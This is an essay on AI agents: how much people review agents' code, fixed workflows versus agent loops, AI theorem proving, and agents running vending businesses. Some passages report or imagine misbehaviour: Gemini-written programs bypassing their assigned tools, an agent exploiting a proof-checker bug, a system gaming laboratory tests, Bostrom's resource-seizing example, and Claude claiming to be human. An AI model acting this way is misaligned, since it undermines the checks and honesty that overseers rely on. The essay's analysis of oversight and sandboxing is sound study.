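Estimates of how often people review agents' code in public projects vary widely. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents on GitHub, examined a sample of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). It found no human reviewer for 44% of them. In a sample of 268 from mid-July to mid-August, the share was 55% (Amplifying, 2026). In the May and June sample, people had reviewed 88% of Cursor's merged pull requests but only a third of Claude Code's.

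A longer series points the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for code written by people. But for 40% of agent pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent to write the code. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

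Some counts of reviewed code include reviews by other AI systems. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent pull requests received some review, but AI agents alone reviewed 58% of those, so only about 30% of all agent pull requests had a recorded human review. AI agents were also the only reviewers for 53% of the human-written pull requests that received a review, so companies and volunteers are also delegating the review of people's code to AI.

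People can have little involvement in reviewing code, even when it comes from an unfamiliar source. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79% of 364 merged agent pull requests had no exchange of feedback and no reviewer edits. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people used AI to write pull requests for code they had not worked on before, about 80% were merged without any explicit review. Among pull requests written without AI, those from newcomers to the code received the most feedback.

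A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody looked at the code, since a programmer may have read it as the agent wrote. Some projects also treat agents more strictly than people. In five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers merged 12% of agent pull requests that lacked approval from another person or account, compared with 61% of human pull requests without such approval. Human authors often merged their own unapproved work, while agents' work usually waited for someone else. Maintainers merged 95% of approved agent pull requests and 96% of approved human ones. Reviewers may also have to work harder on AI's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 280,000 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

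That extra work is easier to justify if agents' code causes more problems than human code, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but OpenHands' commits 34% more often. Low revert rates encourage companies to cut back on review. But they are weak evidence of safety, because developers revert faulty code only after someone notices the fault, which is less likely when nobody has read the code.

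## Fixed workflows compared with agents

Researchers can separate the value of planning from that of a better language model by running the same model both as a fixed workflow, with steps that a programmer set in advance, and as an agent that chooses its own steps.

### One model, two arrangements

Suppose a user asks how much a company's revenue grew last year, and the figures are in its annual report. A fixed workflow might call the model once to find the right table and again to copy out two revenue figures, then use ordinary code to calculate the percentage. Every question goes through the same steps, so the model never decides what to do next.

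An agent usually runs in a loop known as ReAct, for "reason" and "act". The model reasons about what it needs, calls a tool such as a document search, and observes the result. It then reasons again with that result, and repeats the loop until it decides it can answer. If the table covers only one year, the agent can look for another table, whereas the workflow can do that only if its programmer foresaw the problem.

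This freedom costs money, partly because the model normally rereads the whole history at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. An agent that takes ten steps reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 55,000. A ten-step workflow that passes each step only the 1,000 tokens it needs reads 10,000. Providers often charge less for text that a model has just read, so the difference in price is often smaller than the difference in tokens.

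### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed workflows with agents on 19 tasks in areas including finance, mathematics, planning and health, using DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout. Each team member spent about six weeks building and refining workflows for one to three of the tasks. The agent had the same tools as the workflow, including "pseudo-tools" that hand a small part of the problem to a separate model call. The team also tested a single model call with no tools.

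The table shows the share of correct results on some of the tasks, and the cost of running 100 examples.

| Task | Workflow | Agent | Single call | Workflow cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (company finances) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| RuleArena (tax rules) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
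| Date understanding | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Penguins in a table (logic) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| tau-bench retail (customer service) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks and cheaper on all of them. On FinQA, a correct answer cost about 0.16 cents with the workflow and 3 cents with the agent. Kumar and colleagues call the agent's extra cost an "agentic tax". They add that the agent was often fragile because many of its tool calls failed.

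The retail task shows why a buyer might still pay more for an agent. Per 100 customers, the agent cost $2.28 more than the workflow and succeeded four more times, so each extra success cost 57 cents. That is about six times the workflow's average of 9 cents per success, but a shop would probably pay more than 57 cents to have an employee deal with the customer. According to Anthropic's developer guide, several companies charge for customer support per successful resolution. Such a company would choose the agent whenever it earned more than 57 cents per resolution.

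Four extra successes could also be luck. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses a statistical test to compare agents that counts only the cases where one system succeeds and the other fails. With four such cases, all in the agent's favour, the probability of a result this one-sided arising by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. It would take six such cases, all in the agent's favour, to get below the usual 5% threshold. So if the retail test had 100 cases, it couldn't show that the agent was better. The 43-point gap on FinQA is much harder to attribute to chance.

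### What the workflow had that the agent lacked

The people who built the workflows had studied each task and worked out a good procedure, whereas the agent started from a general description. Some of the workflows' advantage may therefore come from the procedure itself rather than from the fixed order of steps. When the team tuned the prompts for a single call, the call's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, level with the agent. Tuning without instructions that suggested a procedure raised the score only to 0.50. An agent with the workflow's procedure written into its prompt might have closed much of the gap.

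Better tools helped the agent too. A program extracted useful reasoning steps from records of earlier attempts and turned them into new pseudo-tools. On three sets of reasoning puzzles, an agent with these tools had an average accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the hand-built workflows, but cost nearly ten times as much. The workflows' advantage in accuracy seems to depend on the engineering, while their advantage in price is more robust.

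Needing six weeks of human work seriously limits the workflows' appeal, but a stronger model can now do much of that work. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write workflows, study their failures and revise them. On eight tasks, its best set averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for those built by hand. The 0.76 somewhat overstates Gemini's performance, because it comes from the best of several rounds. For three tasks, Gemini found that an ordinary program could do the job without calling a language model. One such program raised the score for planning meetings from 0.37 to 1.00.

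In this arrangement, a system that behaves much like an agent designs a fixed program. Drexler had imagined something similar, with development systems producing narrow services. People do lose some control over the result, since Gemini's programs sometimes bypassed the tools they were meant to use.

The results also come from a model well behind the current best. A better model helps a long agent loop much more than a short workflow, because errors accumulate over the steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete five steps 90% of the time but 40 steps only 45% of the time. At 99.9% per step, those figures rise to 99.5% and 96%.

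### Repairing code in fixed stages

An agent seems the natural choice for repairing software, since human programmers search, edit and test in whatever order the problem demands. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, doubted that a machine had to work in the same way. Their system handles every bug report in three stages:

1. Localisation: the model picks suspicious files from an outline of the project, with help from a text search. It then narrows them down to particular functions and finally to the places that need editing.
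2. Repair: the model writes several possible patches for those places.
3. Validation: the model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs these and the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow, solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. No open-source agent did better at the time, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1. Xia and colleagues argued that agents did worse because they could take 30 or 40 turns, misused their tools, and based later steps on earlier mistakes. These were faults of 2024's language models, so the argument was likely to weaken as the models improved.

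A year later, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a model specifically for this kind of workflow. The model writes 40 patches and 40 tests for each bug. A program then gives each patch a score:

*S* = (share of failing tests that the patch fixes) + (share of passing tests that still pass)

A patch that fixes 75% of the failing tests and preserves 95% of the passing ones scores 1.70, which beats the 1.60 for a patch that fixes 90% but preserves 70%. With this method, Kimi-Dev solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human experts checked. After some extra training, the same model solved 48.6% as an agent.

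Nearly all of the workflow's lead came from making many attempts at each problem and choosing among them, while the agent had only one attempt. When the workflow produced one patch and one test, it solved 48.0% of the problems. A developer could also have an agent make many attempts and choose among them. Yang and colleagues treat the workflow as a step towards an agent, not as the end product. They argue that training on separate stages, where success is easy to check, teaches a model skills that it can later use as an agent.

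Agents have since far exceeded both results. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which gives every model the same minimal agent loop and a command line as its only tool, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% at an average cost of $0.10, a seventh of what Agentless cost on a similar set of problems. DeepSeek V3.2, a close successor to the model that Kumar and colleagues used, solved 67.6%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

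These scores show that the confusion Xia and colleagues described no longer keeps agents from doing well on problems of this size. They don't prove that the loop is the better design, since a fixed workflow built around DeepSeek V4 Pro might also do very well. With either design, high scores overstate the quality of the code, because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of earlier systems in which 29.6% of plausible fixes broke something else or failed stricter testing.

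Developers can also combine the designs. *XFlow* (2026) reports that adding a programmed protocol to an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score on the same benchmark from 77.4% to 79.8%. The protocol prevented the agent from skipping steps such as running the relevant tests. A later version of the model scored 88.8% without the protocol in Vals AI's tests, so waiting for a better model may have helped more than adding the protocol.

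### Harder and more varied work

More recent comparisons don't all favour the same design. *OmniCode* (2026) compared an agent with Aider, a tool that follows a fixed pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. The agent did better on most kinds of software task and in most programming languages. Aider did about as well on simpler tasks but seemed to do poorly on work that needed a lot of trial and error.

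*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, which was to turn a factory's scheduling needs into a mathematical model and then into working code. A workflow that divided the job among several agents succeeded in 59.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% for a single agent and 14.8% for a direct call to the model. The workflow took 43% more time and used 66% more tokens than the single agent. Both formulated the problem correctly in about 78% of runs, so the difference in their success rates came from writing the code.

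*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes two runs with Claude Opus 5, one using an agent loop and the other a scripted team of agents, that settled on the same files. The agent loop cost about 40% as much as the scripted team and took about the same time per file. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, but it shows that the price advantage Kumar and colleagues found for workflows doesn't always hold. A workflow can waste money on steps that a strong model would skip.

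Fixed workflows have the most trouble when the type of task isn't known in advance. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *OOPMAS*, gave a mix of programming, mathematics and reading questions to several systems that design workflows automatically. One of these, AFlow, produced a single workflow that got 90% of the programming questions right and none of the others. Cheng and colleagues' own system, which writes a new workflow for each question, scored 89.6% overall. It had a lot of help, because a program scored its answers and let it repair the failures over five rounds.

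A system that designs a procedure for each new question does part of the programmer's job. It still settles on a plan before carrying it out, so it is less flexible than an agent that reconsiders after every step. But the model chooses the steps, so its success on mixed questions counts in favour of letting models do so.

### What companies have put to use

Companies have been more cautious than the benchmarks might suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or trialled what they called agents, and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One system, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some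 freedom within each step but can't change the sequence.

In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The teams said they deliberately limited autonomy because reliability was their biggest problem. Some let a system read a company's live data but not change it. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

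Pan and colleagues also report that 83% of those who had evaluated alternatives preferred agents to ordinary software or human labour. This is weak evidence about the choice between agents and fixed workflows, since many of the "agents" were fixed workflows. The respondents had also already chosen to build an agent. The interviews and survey ended in November 2025, before the strongest current models existed.

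AI systems appear to have gained more power to act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools that developers made for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools only fetch or analyse information, while others change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Over that period, the share of use that went to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let a model control a web browser or a whole computer.

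Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool. Software development accounted for 90% of those downloads. Fixed workflows can also send emails, so the trend is better evidence that people are moving away from tool AI, in which people do the acting, than that they are moving towards AI that plans. Still, control of a whole browser is most useful to a system that can decide where to click. Most tools that act are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein found rapid growth in tools for making financial transactions.

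Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines one agent, Claude Code. Its median turn, measured from when it starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the agent already had.

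New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Drexler would describe this as a change from participation to monitoring.

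In systems that customers built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones. About 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, which would be about four a day for an agent that took 500 actions a day. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the work later.

### Why familiar tasks suit workflows

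A workflow costs money to build but usually saves money on each use, so it pays off if the same task comes up often enough. Suppose an engineer takes one week to build a workflow, at a cost of $3,000. Based on the averages that Kumar and colleagues found, for every 100 tasks the workflow would cost $0.96 less than an agent and give eight more correct answers. The savings alone would take more than 310,000 tasks to cover the $3,000. If each extra correct answer is worth $1, the workflow pays for itself after about 33,500 tasks.

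An insurer may well process that many claims of one type. An office with 300 kinds of task that each come up 100 times a year would never recover the cost of 300 workflows, but it could give an agent a short written instruction for each one. Changing a task later is also cheaper with an agent. Hassan and colleagues point out that people can redirect an agent in ordinary language, whereas someone has to reprogram a workflow.

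Firms also value knowing what a system can do. If a workflow has no step that issues refunds, it can't issue one by mistake, and its owner can estimate each month's bill. An agent may take an unexpected route, which is an advantage on unfamiliar jobs but a risk on familiar ones. The Anthropic guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems whose steps nobody can predict. For example, a programmer can list the stages of an insurance claim in advance, but not the steps needed to find out why a website crashed.

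None of the work in these experiments needs strategic awareness, so the experiments test only the value of planning. For familiar work, a fixed workflow is often a good substitute for an agent, and cheaper engineering will make workflows worth building for more kinds of work. If a model could build the $3,000 workflow for $30, the workflow would pay for itself after about 335 tasks instead of 33,500. But the model would still need examples with known answers to test its design, and a new problem doesn't come with any. A company might therefore use an agent for a task the first few hundred times, then have the agent write a workflow for the rest.

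## Proving theorems with AI

An unsolved problem in mathematics comes with no worked examples, and nobody can list the steps to its solution in advance. Someone who wants to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers has to decide what to establish first, such as that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. They also have to think of multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding 1, which makes the rest of the proof easy. On harder problems, mathematicians divide up the work and abandon approaches that lead nowhere. All of this takes planning, but an AI could do it without knowing who owns its computer or what would happen if someone switched it off. Mathematics therefore helps separate agentic planning from strategic awareness, which the argument about risk joins together.

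### From guided search to teams of agents

Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It searches for a proof much as AlphaGo searches for a move. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a large neural network examines what remains to be proved and suggests steps to try. A search program then explores the promising ones further.

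Suppose AlphaProof has to prove a formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. One possible step, induction, splits the goal in two. AlphaProof must then show that the formula holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Only one of the possible steps has to succeed, but if that step splits the goal, AlphaProof has to prove both parts. Lean rejects invalid steps at once, but it doesn't detect valid steps that lead nowhere, so AlphaProof also learns to estimate how promising each position is.

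Like AlphaGo, AlphaProof arguably counts as an agent because it compares sequences of steps by where they lead. But its model of the world contains only statements and proof steps, so it has no strategic awareness.

Newer provers often give a general language model access to Lean and let it decide how to proceed. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system of this kind. The model edits a proof, receives Lean's error messages and can search a library of established mathematics. A separate program checks each proof it submits. If the proof fails, another model call summarises the progress and the failed approaches, and the model continues from that summary. One successful attempt took 1,123 such rounds, and one lasted 95 hours. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the system settled eight of 236 problems listed as open.

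Some evidence suggests that long proofs need this ability to change course. *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed on every proof benchmark when a team of agents could no longer return to earlier steps or revise its plan. However, removing a part from a system designed around it may reduce accuracy more than never including it would. *CAM-Bench* (2026) compares an agent that repairs its proofs with 32 independent attempts by a model that gets no feedback, but notes that the two used different amounts of computation.

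### Ten thousand agents, and one mathematician with Claude

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

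OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found the proof. Its researchers gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that breakdown is possible and others that it is not. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

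The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would have needed a century to work the same number of hours, so the large team at least made the work much faster.

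People still did some of the planning. They chose the problem, moved the agents and decided when to share ideas. They had also heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which gave them a hint that the problem might now be solvable. Scientific American traces the idea of exploiting the outside force to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been developing it for about a year with help from language models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work.

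On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes how he and Anthropic's Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude worked out how long a chain of constructions the argument needed. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, so he could not have supplied those parts himself. The project took about six weeks.

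In an earlier attempt, Anthropic had asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove it but found a different new result. Alpöge's direction may explain why the second attempt went better, but so may improvements to the model or new mathematics that others had published since. Nobody has rerun either project with the same model and budget but a different arrangement. The two proofs show that agents with some human direction can do mathematics this difficult, but they don't show that agents are necessary.

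### Comparisons at similar cost

Researchers have made fairer comparisons on smaller problems. Goedel-Architect, one of the systems Moalla and colleagues tested against, plans a set of lemmas (intermediate results) and assigns a separate agent to each. With a DeepSeek model, it solved 597 of 672 university competition problems at $1.47 per problem, using four runs and draft proofs in ordinary language. The simple loop, with the same model, solved 598 in one run at $1.08 per problem. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, the loop was also more cost-effective than DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus when both used the same language model.

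AlphaProof Nexus keeps a pool of unfinished proofs. Some agents modify them, others rank them, and AlphaProof can fill in the gaps. It settled 44 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same conjectures to a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with a few basic tools, which settled 147 at a similar cost of about $10 per success. Claude was newer than the model in AlphaProof Nexus, which may explain much of the gap. But Adamczewski also found that letting agents delegate work to others made no difference to their accuracy on a sample of 100 conjectures.

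Structured search does better in some other tests. *LEVER* (2026) reports that a system that splits proofs into parts solved 96.3% of 80 problems on a budget of $3 each, while a single agent solved 80.0% and the system cost 34% less. Some of that gap may come from the choice of agent, since Moalla and colleagues found large differences between simple loops running the same model. *IneqAgent* (2026) reports a similar advantage for searching over lemmas when the budget per problem is small.

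These results may be consistent. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) studied proofs that computer programs meet their specifications. A coordinated search solved more problems of medium difficulty and used fewer tokens, but a single uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest ones. Perhaps imposed structure saves money on ordinary problems but hinders the model when a problem needs an unusual approach. If so, a buyer with hard problems would have a reason to let the model direct its own work. These tests were all far smaller than the Navier–Stokes project, though, so they can't show whether it needed 10,000 agents. They also compare one kind of planner with another, so they don't show how well a system that did no planning would do.

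### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The day after its release, mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed the following:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
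2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept every step.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Mathematicians will take much longer to understand the argument. Two days after the release, a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), still relied on thirteen steps that it didn't prove. But mathematicians didn't need to understand the proof, or know anything about Claude's objectives, to be sure that it was correct, because an invalid proof would have failed the check even if Claude had wanted to deceive them.

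People do have to check the statement carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

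The checking program could also have a bug that an agent might exploit instead of finding a proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, created a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he calls the danger theoretical, since he has never seen an agent try this without being asked to.

Checking a proof also doesn't show users what the agent did while looking for it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI system that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The resulting proof might be flawless, so users need to restrict the agent as well as check its work. Adamczewski ran each agent in an isolated environment without network access and let only the text of the proof out. A second isolated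 environment compiled the proof, because Lean code can run other commands as it compiles, and a third checked the result. Such isolation is practical in mathematics because a prover can do its job without access to the outside world.

Most other work lacks such a reliable check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedical research as "slow, costly, and partially informative". Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which one works, and a laboratory test gives the right answer 95% of the time. The test will probably pass the good drug, but it will also pass about 50 of the 999 bad ones, so a drug that passes has only about a 2% chance of working. Testing all 1,000 at $10,000 each would cost $10 million. If the system instead proposed 1,000 proofs, of which one was correct, Lean would reject the other 999 for very little money.

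An untrustworthy system makes the problem worse. If it knew the test's weaknesses, it could propose drugs that pass without working, or that cause harm the test can't detect. Researchers could run more tests, but some side effects take years to appear, so they would have to trust the system's motives more than mathematicians do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the guarantee that protects mathematicians would not carry over, because tests of a new AI system usually show how well it performs, which is easier to measure than what it would do with more power.

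### Provers that know about the world

AlphaProof shows that a system can plan proofs without any knowledge of people or power, but general models have since overtaken it. AlphaProof solved 50 of 100 research problems with known solutions. In a loop that Moalla and colleagues built, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, matched that with a spending limit of about $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 with a larger budget. V4 Flash also solved 43 problems in advanced algebra, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs.

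Someone who wants the best theorem prover will now probably choose a general model, which also has knowledge of companies and governments. This supports Carlsmith's argument about the available techniques. In hurricane forecasting, by contrast, a specialised system is among the best available.

It is less clear that the extra knowledge makes these models better at mathematics. They have also had enormous amounts of training, much of it on mathematics and programming. A model with as much training but little knowledge of human affairs might do just as well. However, a developer would have little commercial reason to build one, since it can sell a general model to mathematicians and everyone else.

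Knowing about power amounts to strategic awareness only if the system uses that knowledge in its plans. A model choosing a lemma has no obvious use for what it knows about data centres. But Adamczewski's agents could look up how much time and computation they had left, and he notes that knowing this may have affected how they worked. An agent that plans around such limits already represents computation as something that helps it succeed. That is still far from trying to get more, but a general model already has much of the knowledge it would need to plan how to get it, whereas AlphaProof has none.

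## Agents that run a business

Running a business requires knowledge of money, rivals and the law, which an AI doesn't need to prove theorems. It is also a long, open-ended and competitive task whose purpose is to gain resources. If agents with strategic awareness are uniquely useful anywhere, they should be useful here. Much of the evidence comes from one company, Andon Labs, which gives AI agents simulated businesses to run and has put others in charge of real ones.

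### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can stay coherent over a long job by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each step was easy, but performance often deteriorated as a run went on. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The model still had the highest average in the paper, $2,218 in cash and inventory. The one person who tried the same task finished with $844, but one result is too little evidence to say how people in general would do.

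A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, followed in late 2025. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. A run lasts a simulated year but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance.

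The market is also more difficult in the new version. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a deal, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

The table shows how the best scores rose. The last figure comes from a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

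| Model | Reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

Newer models don't always do better. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models for other work, came twelfth with $9,628. The models also differ greatly in price. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428 and Astra averaged $1,087 more, but the difference is only $381 after subtracting those costs.

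Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make roughly $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best score so far. The estimate assumes that the player stocks the most profitable product the early models found, bargains suppliers down to half price, and uses the first 60 days of sales to work out how best to fill the machine.

### What a formula could do

Shops have used formulas for much of this work since long before language models. A common rule is to reorder a product when the stock falls to

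*R* = *dL* + *zs*√*L*

where *d* is average daily sales, *L* is the delivery time in days, *s* is the standard deviation of daily sales, and *z* sets the safety margin. Suppose a machine sells 10 cans a day with a standard deviation of 3, and delivery takes 4 days. For a 95% chance of not running out, *z* is about 1.65, so the owner should reorder at 40 + 1.65 × 3 × 2, or about 50 cans.

A program could also calculate the best price for each product, because the simulator generates sales from a formula. Each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. For example, if a drink costs the owner $1 a can and sells 10 cans a day at $2.50, and each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2%, then at $3 the machine sells 6 cans and makes a profit of $12 a day. The best price is about $2.38, at which the machine sells 11 cans and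 makes about $15.13. A program could estimate the three quantities from a few weeks of sales and find that price.

A pricing formula can't lower what the supplier charges, though. If the owner bargains the cost of the can down to 60 cents, the most profitable selling price drops to about $2.18 and the daily profit rises to $19.85. Andon Labs found that the best models stayed steadily active all year and got good prices, either by bargaining persistently with suppliers or by finding better ones.

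Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model, a weak performer, often left its machine mostly empty and wouldn't lower the price of a Coke even when sales stopped. The restocking and pricing rules above would have prevented both mistakes. But Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as its predecessor did, and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". A formula can't recognise a scam it wasn't built to detect, or forecast demand for a product nobody has sold before.

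The public leaderboard ranks language models, so it doesn't show how a fixed policy would score. The closest thing to a benchmark for a fixed policy is the $63,000 estimate, but that is a calculation that assumes half-price supplies. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five other simulations of shops and online stores that score sellers mainly by how much they earn, and warns that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. A high balance could come from clever bargaining or from keeping the machine full.

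A direct test would use the two formulas to set stock and prices, and a language model only to bargain with suppliers and answer customers. If this system earned about as much as GPT-6 Astra, letting a model choose its own steps would add little to this kind of business. But the system might still be an agent, since a program that chose its suppliers, orders and prices by predicted profit could be one once its parts were joined, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

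### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and it gave employees a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were employees. Staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, for much less than it had paid. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

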